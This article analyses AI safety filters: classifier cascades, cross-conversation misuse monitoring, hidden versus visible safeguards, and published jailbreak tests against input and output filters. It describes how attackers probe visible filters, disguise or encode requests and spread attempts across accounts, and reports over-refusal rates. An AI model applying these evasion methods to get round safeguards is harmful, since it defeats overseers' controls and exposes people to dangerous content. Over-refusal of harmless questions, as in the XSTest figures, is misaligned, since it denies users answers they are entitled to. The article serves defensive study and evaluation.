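OpenAI gave a detailed account of its filters in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on July 9. GPT-5.6 is a family of three models: Sol, the most capable, Terra, a cheaper one, and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. On Sol and Terra, OpenAI added activation classifiers that can interrupt a reply:

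1. The classifier reads the model's internal state as it writes.
2. If the pattern suggests that harmful content may be coming, the system stops sending text to the user.
3. A separate check decides whether the content is harmful.
4. If it is, the system blocks the reply. Otherwise the text starts to flow again.

A false alarm at the second step briefly delays the answer instead of blocking it. The arrangement also reduces the need to retract text if the classifier reacts before the harmful part is sent. OpenAI does not say in its description how long pauses last or how many end in a block.

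All three models also have a cascade of two filters that scans the messages in every conversation. First, a fast classifier checks whether a text concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. It checks only the topic, so it should flag a school question about viruses as well as a request for a weapon. A second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, then classifies the reply using a detailed list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high.

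The division of labour makes sense because topics are easier to recognise than intentions. But if the first classifier misses a conversation's topic, the reasoner never checks that conversation. For example, a reply that disguises chemicals as food flavourings might be classified as cookery. Sol and Terra have some protection against this because OpenAI runs two topic classifiers on them, one on text and the other on activations, and a flag from either is enough to send the conversation to the reasoner.

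On a test set of deliberately difficult cases, the whole cascade flagged 94.8% of the high-risk biology material and 80.6% of the cybersecurity material. OpenAI gives no false positive rate with these figures. It reports that Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block about ten times as much "potentially harmful activity" as those on earlier models, and admits that this causes friction for harmless users. The increase doesn't show how much of the additional blocked activity was dangerous.

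If a filter blocks a prompt, ChatGPT offers to retry it on a less capable model. Claude's fallback is similar, but it switches models by default instead of leaving the choice to the user. With either product, an honest user can usually get some answer, and the company keeps its strongest model from answering the request.

This cascade covers only two subjects. Other protections depend on the user. ChatGPT estimates users' ages and further restricts sexual content and gore for those who appear to be under 18. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, a later model, applies the rules for minors more consistently than Sol did.

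Astra's monitor for unauthorised actions by the model interrupts users differently. OpenAI said before the release in September that if the monitor stops a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, its coding tool, the user may have to review the action before the model continues. When developers call Astra from their own software through the API, the task ends instead. OpenAI warns that its checks on Astra may slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

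### Patterns that no single message contains

Both companies also look for misuse that only becomes visible over many conversations. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 describes automated systems that search for unsafe patterns "across conversations". They could connect the harmless-looking ransomware functions that a user requests in separate chats.

A simple calculation shows how weak signals add up. Suppose that one user in 100,000 is assembling ransomware, and that each of that person's requests is three times as likely to come from such a user as from an ordinary programmer. If the requests are independent pieces of evidence, then after *n* of them

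odds that the user is dangerous = (1 / 99,999) × 3^*n*

After one request the probability is about 3 in 100,000, which is far too low to justify blocking. After ten it is about 37%, which would easily justify a closer look. A filter that reads one message at a time starts again from 1 in 100,000 with each message. Real requests are not independent, however. A programmer who asks one question about encryption will often ask several more, so ten requests would be weaker evidence than the 37% suggests.

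A monitor that tracks an account can count failed attempts as evidence, whereas a filter without memory treats a user's twentieth attempt at a forbidden question exactly like the first. Few innocent users would be blocked 19 times in a row on the same dangerous subject. OpenAI mentions repeated attempts to link software exploits together, or to get usable help with restricted biology, as reasons to act against an account.

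When an account crosses a risk threshold, OpenAI may run a deeper automated review and then, in some cases, have a person look at it. OpenAI can then monitor the account more closely, apply stricter filters, invite the user to apply for one of its programmes for vetted professionals, or ban the account. The account's long-term record can therefore change how the real-time filters treat the next message, though the user may notice only that ChatGPT has started to refuse more.

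This layer is slow, though, because the user already has the earlier replies by the time a pattern appears. It also needs a way to link each person's conversations. A business that builds its own chatbot on OpenAI's models may serve thousands of people through one account, so OpenAI lets it attach an identifier to each person's requests. Without one, OpenAI might have to restrict the whole business for one customer's actions.

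Conversations also have to be stored before anyone can search across them. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it began keeping all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. One reason it gave was that some attacks are spread over many requests. It promised to log every case of human access and not to train models on the data. By September it had developed an alternative in which business customers keep the data on their own cloud systems and, by default, do any human review themselves. Until that is ready, eligible customers can use Fable with no data retention, which presumably makes it harder for Anthropic to connect their requests.

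### Should a filter announce itself?

In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Anthropic said it hid its safeguard against frontier LLM development because a visible one would take longer to release. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. The company said a hidden one can be narrower, which means fewer false positives.

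Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, accepts that logic. A visible switch to a weaker model gives every user an "oracle", a way to tell after each attempt whether the filter fired. An attacker can change a few words, resend the prompt, and keep the versions that get through. Brown and colleagues' search for suffixes relied on similar feedback. To withstand this, the developer has to widen the filter's safety margin, which blocks more harmless requests.

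A notice can reveal more than whether a request was blocked. Developers can see from Claude's refusal category which subject the classifier detected, and the timing hints at which stage blocked the request. An attacker blocked before the first word knows to disguise the prompt, while one blocked halfway through the reply learns that the prompt passed at first and that the reply probably needs disguising. If the safeguard is hidden, the attacker gets a fluent answer and has to work out whether it is any good, which can take hours if the answer is code for training a large model.

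It is hard to measure how much this feedback helps. OpenAI let its outside testers see the classifiers' labels and the safety reasoner's chain of thought live, which it noted real attackers could not do. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, also received the exact wording of the policy. It found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours. But its staff are experts, and OpenAI reports no comparison with equally skilled testers who lacked the extra information.

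The case for notices is that honest users need to know what they are getting. Users who see that Opus answered can reword the question, use another product or complain, whereas a deliberately weakened answer may leave them looking for the fault in their own work for days. Mowshowitz argues that a hidden filter does damage well beyond the requests it alters. If it alters 0.03% of queries but people worry about 3% of them, a visible filter that fires on 0.3% does less harm, despite firing ten times as often.

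Researchers have another reason to object, because a hidden safeguard corrupts measurements. When Anthropic published Fable 5.1's test results, it could explain that tasks interrupted by a filter scored zero on some tests and were completed by Opus on others. Outsiders testing Fable 5 on AI engineering under the original policy would have recorded the weakened answers as the model's best. They also couldn't check Anthropic's estimate of 0.03%, which many people on social media insisted must be too low. By contrast, anyone could see that a question about protein had triggered the biology filter.

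As Mowshowitz also points out, every AI company uses training to discourage some replies without telling users. But the trained model is the same for everyone, and outsiders can study how it behaves. The hidden safeguard switched on for particular requests, so two people comparing Fable's answers might unknowingly have been comparing two different systems. OpenAI's treatment of accounts it considers higher-risk raises a milder form of the same problem. Astra's refusals are visible, but OpenAI doesn't say in its announcement whether these users learn that a stricter rule applies to them.

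A company can keep the notices and make probing more expensive instead. Anthropic now charges developers for some requests that its filters block before any output, which it says is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. The charge applies to the biology, distillation and frontier LLM filters, which have its lowest false positive rates. Cybersecurity requests blocked before any output remain free, so honest users don't pay for that filter's more frequent mistakes, but attackers aren't charged for those blocked requests either.

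Fable costs $10 per million input tokens, so 10,000 blocked prompts of 1,000 tokens each cost only $100. The better protection is that somebody may notice so many blocked requests from one account. Attackers can spread their attempts over many accounts, though, and Anthropic reports that people who distil its models already use thousands of fake accounts.

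## How much do the stages catch together, and how often do they block wrongly?

Input and output filters often miss the same harmful exchanges, so together they catch fewer than they would if their misses were independent. With independent misses, two filters that each miss one harmful exchange in ten would together miss only one in a hundred. A second filter also adds false alarms.

### Ten jailbreak methods against both stages

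In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues tested filters on both the input and the output of the language model. They merged five public collections of test prompts, removed near-duplicates and kept 417 harmful prompts in ten categories. They paired each one with a harmless prompt on the same topic. For example, a request for a bomb-making tutorial was paired with a request for a tutorial on how bomb technology has evolved.

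The researchers then disguised the harmful prompts with ten published jailbreak methods and sent them to seven language models, though not every method ran on every model. Six filters checked the prompts. Five also checked the replies, without seeing the prompts, while the sixth, GradSafe, works only on prompts.

Xin and colleagues found that at least one filter could detect nearly every method, and concluded that earlier studies had probably overestimated how well jailbreaks work in practice. To interpret that result, it helps to know how the filters treated the same prompts without any disguise:

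| Filter | Harmful prompts flagged | Matched harmless prompts flagged | Time per exchange |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% | 0.03 seconds |
| o3 | 99% | 14% | 7.2 seconds |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% | 40.7 seconds |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 77% | 5% | 0.46 seconds |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% | 0.03 seconds |
| Prompt Guard | 100% | 100% | 0.22 seconds |

In Xin and colleagues' test, Prompt Guard flagged every prompt, so its near-perfect record against jailbreaks doesn't show that it can tell them from harmless prompts. Mariaccia and colleagues had found that the same product flagged only 0.6% of plain harmless prompts. The difference is probably due to the settings. Xin and colleagues added Prompt Guard's score for jailbreaks to its score for injected instructions, which can be high for an ordinary request because the request is also an instruction.

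The results for o3 are better evidence. It rarely let more than 5% of attacks past both stages, but it flagged one in seven of the harmless prompts and cost $9,600 per million exchanges. Llama Guard was fast and had fewer false alarms, but on the open model Mistral 7B it missed 26% of the attacks that split a request into innocent-looking parts and 20% of those that encoded the request.

"At least one filter" is also a generous standard, because it lets the researcher pick the best filter for each attack afterwards, while a developer has to pick before knowing which attacks will come.

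*Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026, but most of its attacks and models date from 2023 and 2024. Few of the people who devised those attacks were trying to get past a filter as well as a language model. Xin and colleagues also had a limited query budget, so they couldn't attack the filters at length. Their results are therefore good evidence of how filters handle known jailbreaks that people reuse, but they show little about how filters would handle an attacker who studies them and adapts.

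### A low detection rate can mean a well-behaved model

The tables in this study are easy to misread. For the output stage, they report

output detection rate = replies flagged / all harmful prompts

The denominator includes prompts that the model refused. A good filter doesn't block refusals, because they are harmless, so each one lowers the rate.

The clearest case is an attack on Qwen2.5 that nested the request inside layers of fiction and never succeeded. OpenAI's service, Llama Guard and o3 all have an output detection rate of 0%, which is correct because there was nothing harmful to detect. InjecGuard wrongly flagged 73% of the replies. The table also lists 27% of the attacks as having "passed" both stages of OpenAI's service, although none produced anything harmful.

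The attack success rate makes it possible to separate the filter's performance from the model's. Let *a* be the share of attacks that get a harmful reply, *d* the share of harmful replies that the filter flags, and *e* the share of harmless replies that it flags. Then

output detection rate = *a* × *d* + (1 − *a*) × *e*

PAIR is an attack in which one language model keeps rewriting a request until another complies. Against Mistral 7B it succeeded 94% of the time, and OpenAI's service flagged 78% of the replies. Depending on *e*, the service caught between 77% and 83% of the harmful replies. Against Llama 2, PAIR succeeded only 25% of the time, and the service flagged 2% of the replies. Refusals explain only part of the drop in flags, because even if every flag was correct, the service caught at most 2/25, or 8%, of the harmful replies. Xin and colleagues suggest that when an attack succeeds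 against a model that is hard to jailbreak, the prompt and the reply tend to be stealthier.

A few numbers in the tables can't be right. For GPT-4 Turbo under PAIR, OpenAI's service flagged 57% of the prompts, so no more than 43% could have passed both stages, but the table lists 50%. Small differences between cells are therefore unreliable.

### Do both stages miss the same attacks?

The row for Mistral 7B under PAIR is free of such contradictions, and it allows a simple test of independence. OpenAI's service flagged 73% of the prompts and 78% of the replies, so it missed 27% at the input and 22% at the output. If the misses were independent, the share passing both would be

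0.27 × 0.22 ≈ 6%

The actual share was 18%, three times as high. With 417 prompts, chance could easily account for a difference of two percentage points, but not twelve.

The three published numbers are enough to fill in the rest:

| | Reply flagged | Reply not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt flagged | 69% | 4% | 73% |
| Prompt not flagged | 9% | 18% | 27% |
| Total | 78% | 22% | 100% |

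The output filter alone caught 78% of the attacks, but it caught only a third of those that the input filter had missed, which is where the developer needed it most. It missed 4 of the 73 replies to prompts that the input filter had flagged (about 5%), and 18 of the 27 replies to prompts that the input filter had not flagged (67%).

Some of the 18% were harmless replies, which the filter was right to pass. PAIR failed in 6% of attempts. If all of those failures are among the 18%, then 12% of the attacks got a harmful reply past both stages. Removing the failures from the table leaves 94 harmful replies per 100 attempts, with 21 misses at the input and 16 at the output. If the two stages missed independently, about 4 harmful replies (21 × 16 / 94) would pass both, rather than 12. So harmless replies can't explain the gap.

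A shared blind spot can. Suppose that 17.5% of the requests concern subjects that the service doesn't look for at either stage. On the rest, suppose that the two stages fail independently and miss 11.5% of prompts and 5.5% of replies. The share passing both would be

0.175 + 0.825 × 0.115 × 0.055 ≈ 18%

These assumptions also give the right totals for each stage, 27% and 22%. Other combinations would fit too, but this one shows how two filters can work almost independently on most subjects and still fail together much more often than you would expect from multiplying their separate failure rates.

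Xin and colleagues' examples of attacks that passed both stages fit this explanation. They come from GPT-4o, also under PAIR and with OpenAI's service as the filter. One is an article presenting the attacks of 11 September 2001 as a possible hoax, and another links 5G networks to COVID-19. The service checks for content such as hate, violence, self-harm and sexual material, and conspiracy theories don't clearly belong to any of those categories. In a third example, which also counts as a pass, the user asked for a drink recipe with a code name for a "banned ingredient", and the model wrote what looks like an ordinary cocktail recipe.

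Llama Guard had a similar problem to OpenAI's service. If its two stages had missed attacks independently, 3% of the PAIR attacks on Mistral would have passed both, but 9% did. A developer might reduce this overlap by using filters with different policies or training data at the two stages. Xin and colleagues always paired a filter with itself, so they didn't test how much this would help.

The overlap was much smaller for the attack that encodes the request and has the model decode it. OpenAI's service flagged 3% of these prompts but 36% of Mistral's replies. If the two stages flagged independently, 62% would pass both, and 64% did. The encoding hid the request from the input filter, but the model replied in readable text. Since the attack succeeded only 42% of the time, the output filter may have caught most of the harmful replies.

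### A purpose-built pair under thousands of hours of attack

Anthropic's first study of constitutional classifiers, from January 2025, is the most thorough test of an input filter working with a filter that reads only the reply. Sharma and colleagues trained the input filter partly to protect the reply filter. They built two main systems, and the study's best-known results don't all come from the same system.

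Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the first system, a prototype. It recruited them through HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay people to find security flaws, and about 183 took an active part. They tried to get the system to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten. The researchers estimate from usage logs that the testers spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. They therefore describe the total as over 3,000 hours.

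Testers submitted 113 reports, and none contained answers to all ten questions, even when an answer needed only half the detail that an unprotected model would give. Nine reports contained answers to more than six questions at that level. When full detail was required, the best report contained answers to five. The testers knew how the system was built, and most could resubmit after learning which of their answers had met the half-detail standard, so they had more help than a real attacker would.

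In many of the best reports, testers exploited the way answers were graded. Some reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others asked for very long answers, which earned marks through their length. Sharma and colleagues believe many high-scoring answers were much less useful than their scores suggest.

The result of the 3,000 hours applies to a prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, too much for a commercial product. Cunningham and colleagues later reported universal jailbreaks against a more practical version of the pair.

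To see what each layer contributed, Sharma and colleagues re-ran a random tenth of the testers' prompts with different layers switched on:

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded |
| --- | --- |
| None | about 16% |
| Refusal training | about 14% |
| Refusal training and input filter | 2% |
| Refusal training and both filters | 0.5% |

The first number is low because testers had often changed the meaning of the question to get it past the filters, so even an unprotected model didn't give the forbidden answer. The output filter stopped three quarters of the attacks that had got past the input filter, whereas OpenAI's service stopped only a third in the Mistral example. The attacks and the scoring differ too much to compare these results directly, but one would expect such a contrast if a developer trained its filters to complement each other. Sharma and colleagues don't report results for the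 output filter alone, so we can't tell from the table whether the two filters fail independently.

They also estimated what partial success would be worth to someone attempting a long scientific procedure. With an unprotected model, they assume that each step works 95% of the time. With the filters, they assume that the attacker gets a full answer 60% of the time and a half-detailed one, which works half the time, in the remaining 40%:

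0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

Over ten steps, the filters would make completing the procedure about 8 times less likely, and over fifty steps, tens of thousands of times less likely. But this calculation assumes the steps are independent, an assumption that proved wrong for the two filters. An attacker who finds one trick that works on every question would get full answers at every step. Someone who fails at one step can also ask again. Sharma and colleagues offer the model only as an illustration.

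### What the practical version blocked and cost

The second system covered only chemical weapons and used smaller classifiers, built from Claude 3.5 Haiku. It refused more than 95% of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without filters. The researchers tested only attempts that had worked on a model without safety training, so the 14% refusal rate doesn't mean that most jailbreaks work.

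Most of that evaluation was based on complete replies, but real users read replies as they stream. Sharma and colleagues therefore took each reply that the output filter had blocked, cut it off where the filter's score first crossed the threshold, and used a language model to judge the text up to that point. Of 10,000 attacks, the system failed to block 330 and stopped another 117 only after harmful information had appeared. These failures make up 4.5% of the attacks, and about a quarter of them were late stops.

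The filters raised the refusal rate on ordinary Claude traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. With a count that small, the true increase could easily be 0.25 or 0.55 points. The increase was larger for chemistry questions, so the extra refusals mostly affected people with a legitimate interest in the subject.

Almost all the added computation came from the input filter. In a sample of real traffic, the average input was 19,323 tokens long, because it included earlier turns and documents, while the average reply was 607 tokens. The input filter thus read about 32 times as much text as the output filter. Since both used the same size of model, the output filter accounted for about 3% of the extra computation, or about 0.7 points of the 23.7% that the two filters together added to the computation for answering. The output filter needs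 little computation because it reads only the reply, which is also why it misses context.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose that 10 of every million messages are harmful, and that a filter catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest. That false positive rate would be very good. Anthropic's 2026 system flags about 0.05% of its traffic in total, including the correct flags. In a million messages, the filter would produce

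- 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 correct flags
- 999,990 × 0.0005 ≈ 500 wrong flags

The share of flags that are right is 9.5 / 509.5, or 1.9%.

A better detection rate would hardly change this. Even if the filter caught all 10 harmful messages, only 2% of its flags would be correct. For half of its flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall about fiftyfold, to about 1 in 100,000.

Whether a 2% hit rate is acceptable depends on what the system does with a flag. The filter in this example wrongly stops 1 message in 2,000. Someone who sends 20 messages a day would lose an answer about every 100 days, which most people would tolerate, especially if another model answered instead. Closing accounts after a single flag would punish about 50 innocent people for every guilty one. Errors also fall unevenly, so some groups are wrongly blocked more often than the average user, as biologists were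 when Claude Fable 5 came out.

With two filters, the total number of wrong blocks depends on how much their mistakes overlap. If the input filter wrongly blocks 0.03% of messages and the output filter 0.02%, the total is 0.05% when they never block the same message, but only 0.03% when the input filter also blocks every message that the output filter wrongly blocks. Fewer users lose an answer when the filters wrongly block the same messages, but more attacks get through when they miss the same attacks.

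Benchmarks hide the base-rate problem because such a large share of their examples is harmful. In the study by Xin and colleagues, where half the undisguised prompts were harmful, 94% of Llama Guard's flags were right. If it also flagged 6% of harmless messages in real traffic, where 10 messages per million were harmful, only about 1 flag in 6,000 would be right. Its false positive rate on real traffic would surely be much lower, since most people don't ask about subjects like the history of bombs. A developer can't learn how much lower from a benchmark, and has to measure it on the product's own traffic. The sample has to be large, because at a false positive rate of 0.05%, 5,000 harmless messages would produce only two or three wrong flags.

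### Which stage blocks more harmless exchanges?

Input filters sometimes block prompts that the model would have answered safely. Li and Zhan (2026) argue in *Safe Responses Matter* that this is the main cause of excessive blocking. They tested filters on two open models that accept images and text, LLaVA 1.6 and Qwen 3.5. They used a vote of five language models to judge whether each reply was harmful, and counted a block as wrong if the reply would have been safe.

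Their own filter, OutGuard, is a set of activation probes trained to recognise harmful replies. They compared it with published filters, including LoD, which also reads the model's internal state but was designed to detect dangerous inputs. They then retrained LoD on their own examples, with labels for the safety of the reply:

| Filter | LLaVA: harmful replies missed | LLaVA: safe replies blocked | Qwen: harmful replies missed | Qwen: safe replies blocked |
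| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LoD as published | 0.3% | 62.5% | 0.0% | 63.9% |
| LoD, retrained on replies | 9.5% | 11.2% | 0.3% | 13.0% |
| OutGuard | 5.5% | 7.5% | 1.2% | 6.3% |

The two versions of LoD give the most useful comparison because they use the same method. Changing what the filter learned to predict removed about four fifths of the wrong blocks, but on LLaVA it also let through far more harmful replies. The retraining changed the examples as well as the labels, so the new labels may not explain the whole drop in wrong blocks.

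A filter that reads the finished output can still block safe replies if it has learned the wrong task. ProGuard, which Li and Zhan classify as this kind of filter, blocked 65% of the safe replies on LLaVA and 69% on Qwen.

These percentages exaggerate what users lose, because many of the safe replies were themselves refusals. A fairer measure is how often the system refuses harmless questions. The systems with older filters refused between 71% and 100% of 250 harmless but alarming-sounding questions from XSTest. With OutGuard the rate fell to 58% on LLaVA and 63% on Qwen, which would still make a chatbot very frustrating to use. XSTest doesn't include images, so Li and Zhan generated some to go with the questions, and the rates may not apply to text-only chatbots.

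### Comparing scores for prompts and replies

On WildGuardTest, a benchmark with labels for both prompts and replies, Lenin and colleagues report an F1 of 95.9 for HaloGuard 1.0, which judges prompts, and 71.9 for HaloGuard 2.0, which judges replies. They point out that the two scores measure different tasks, because each filter has to match a different set of labels. The gap therefore doesn't show that input filters are more accurate than output filters. An input filter counts as correct when it flags a dangerous question, even if the model would have refused it or given a safe answer. HaloGuard 2.0 also reads the prompt, so its score is not that of a reply-only filter.

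Part of the gap arises because F1 falls when harmful examples are rarer, even if the error rates stay the same. Models refuse many harmful prompts, so harmful replies are rarer than harmful prompts and make up only 16.7% of the replies in WildGuardTest. HaloGuard 2.0 missed 30.1% of the harmful replies and wrongly flagged 4.9% of the safe ones. With the same error rates, its F1 would have been 80 instead of 71.9 if half the replies had been harmful. The rest of the gap reflects real misses. Lenin and colleagues observe that the adversarial prompts in this benchmark are easy to flag, but the harmful replies are hard to find.

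Filters that use one model for both tasks allow a cleaner comparison. These are their F1 scores on WildGuardTest and on Aegis 2.0, where almost half of the replies are unsafe:

| Filter | WildGuardTest: prompts | WildGuardTest: replies | Aegis 2.0: prompts | Aegis 2.0: replies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WildGuard | 88.9 | 75.4 | 80.7 | 83.2 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen, 8 billion parameters | 88.9 | 78.9 | 86.1 | 86.1 |
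| PolyGuard-Qwen | 88.1 | 77.9 | 86.3 | 81.9 |
| NemoGuard | 81.6 | 77.5 | 86.8 | 87.6 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 73.0 | 66.4 | 70.6 | 63.7 |

On WildGuardTest, all five did worse on replies. On Aegis 2.0, two did better on replies, two did worse and one scored the same. So judging replies isn't always harder, and the size of the gap depends heavily on the benchmark.

The false positive rates are also hard to compare. HaloGuard 1.0 flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts across seven benchmarks, while HaloGuard 2.0 flagged 14.3% of safe replies across six. The benchmarks differ, and the reply benchmarks include many safe answers to alarming questions, which are rare in ordinary use. To find out which stage wrongly blocks more people, someone would have to run both filters on the same real conversations, let the model answer every time, and count the blocks where the answer was harmless.

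Developers who choose an output filter from a public ranking should check whether the ranking tested output filtering. Artificial Analysis compared guard models on 7,232 prompts and left the reply field empty, so a high rank there is evidence only about input filtering.
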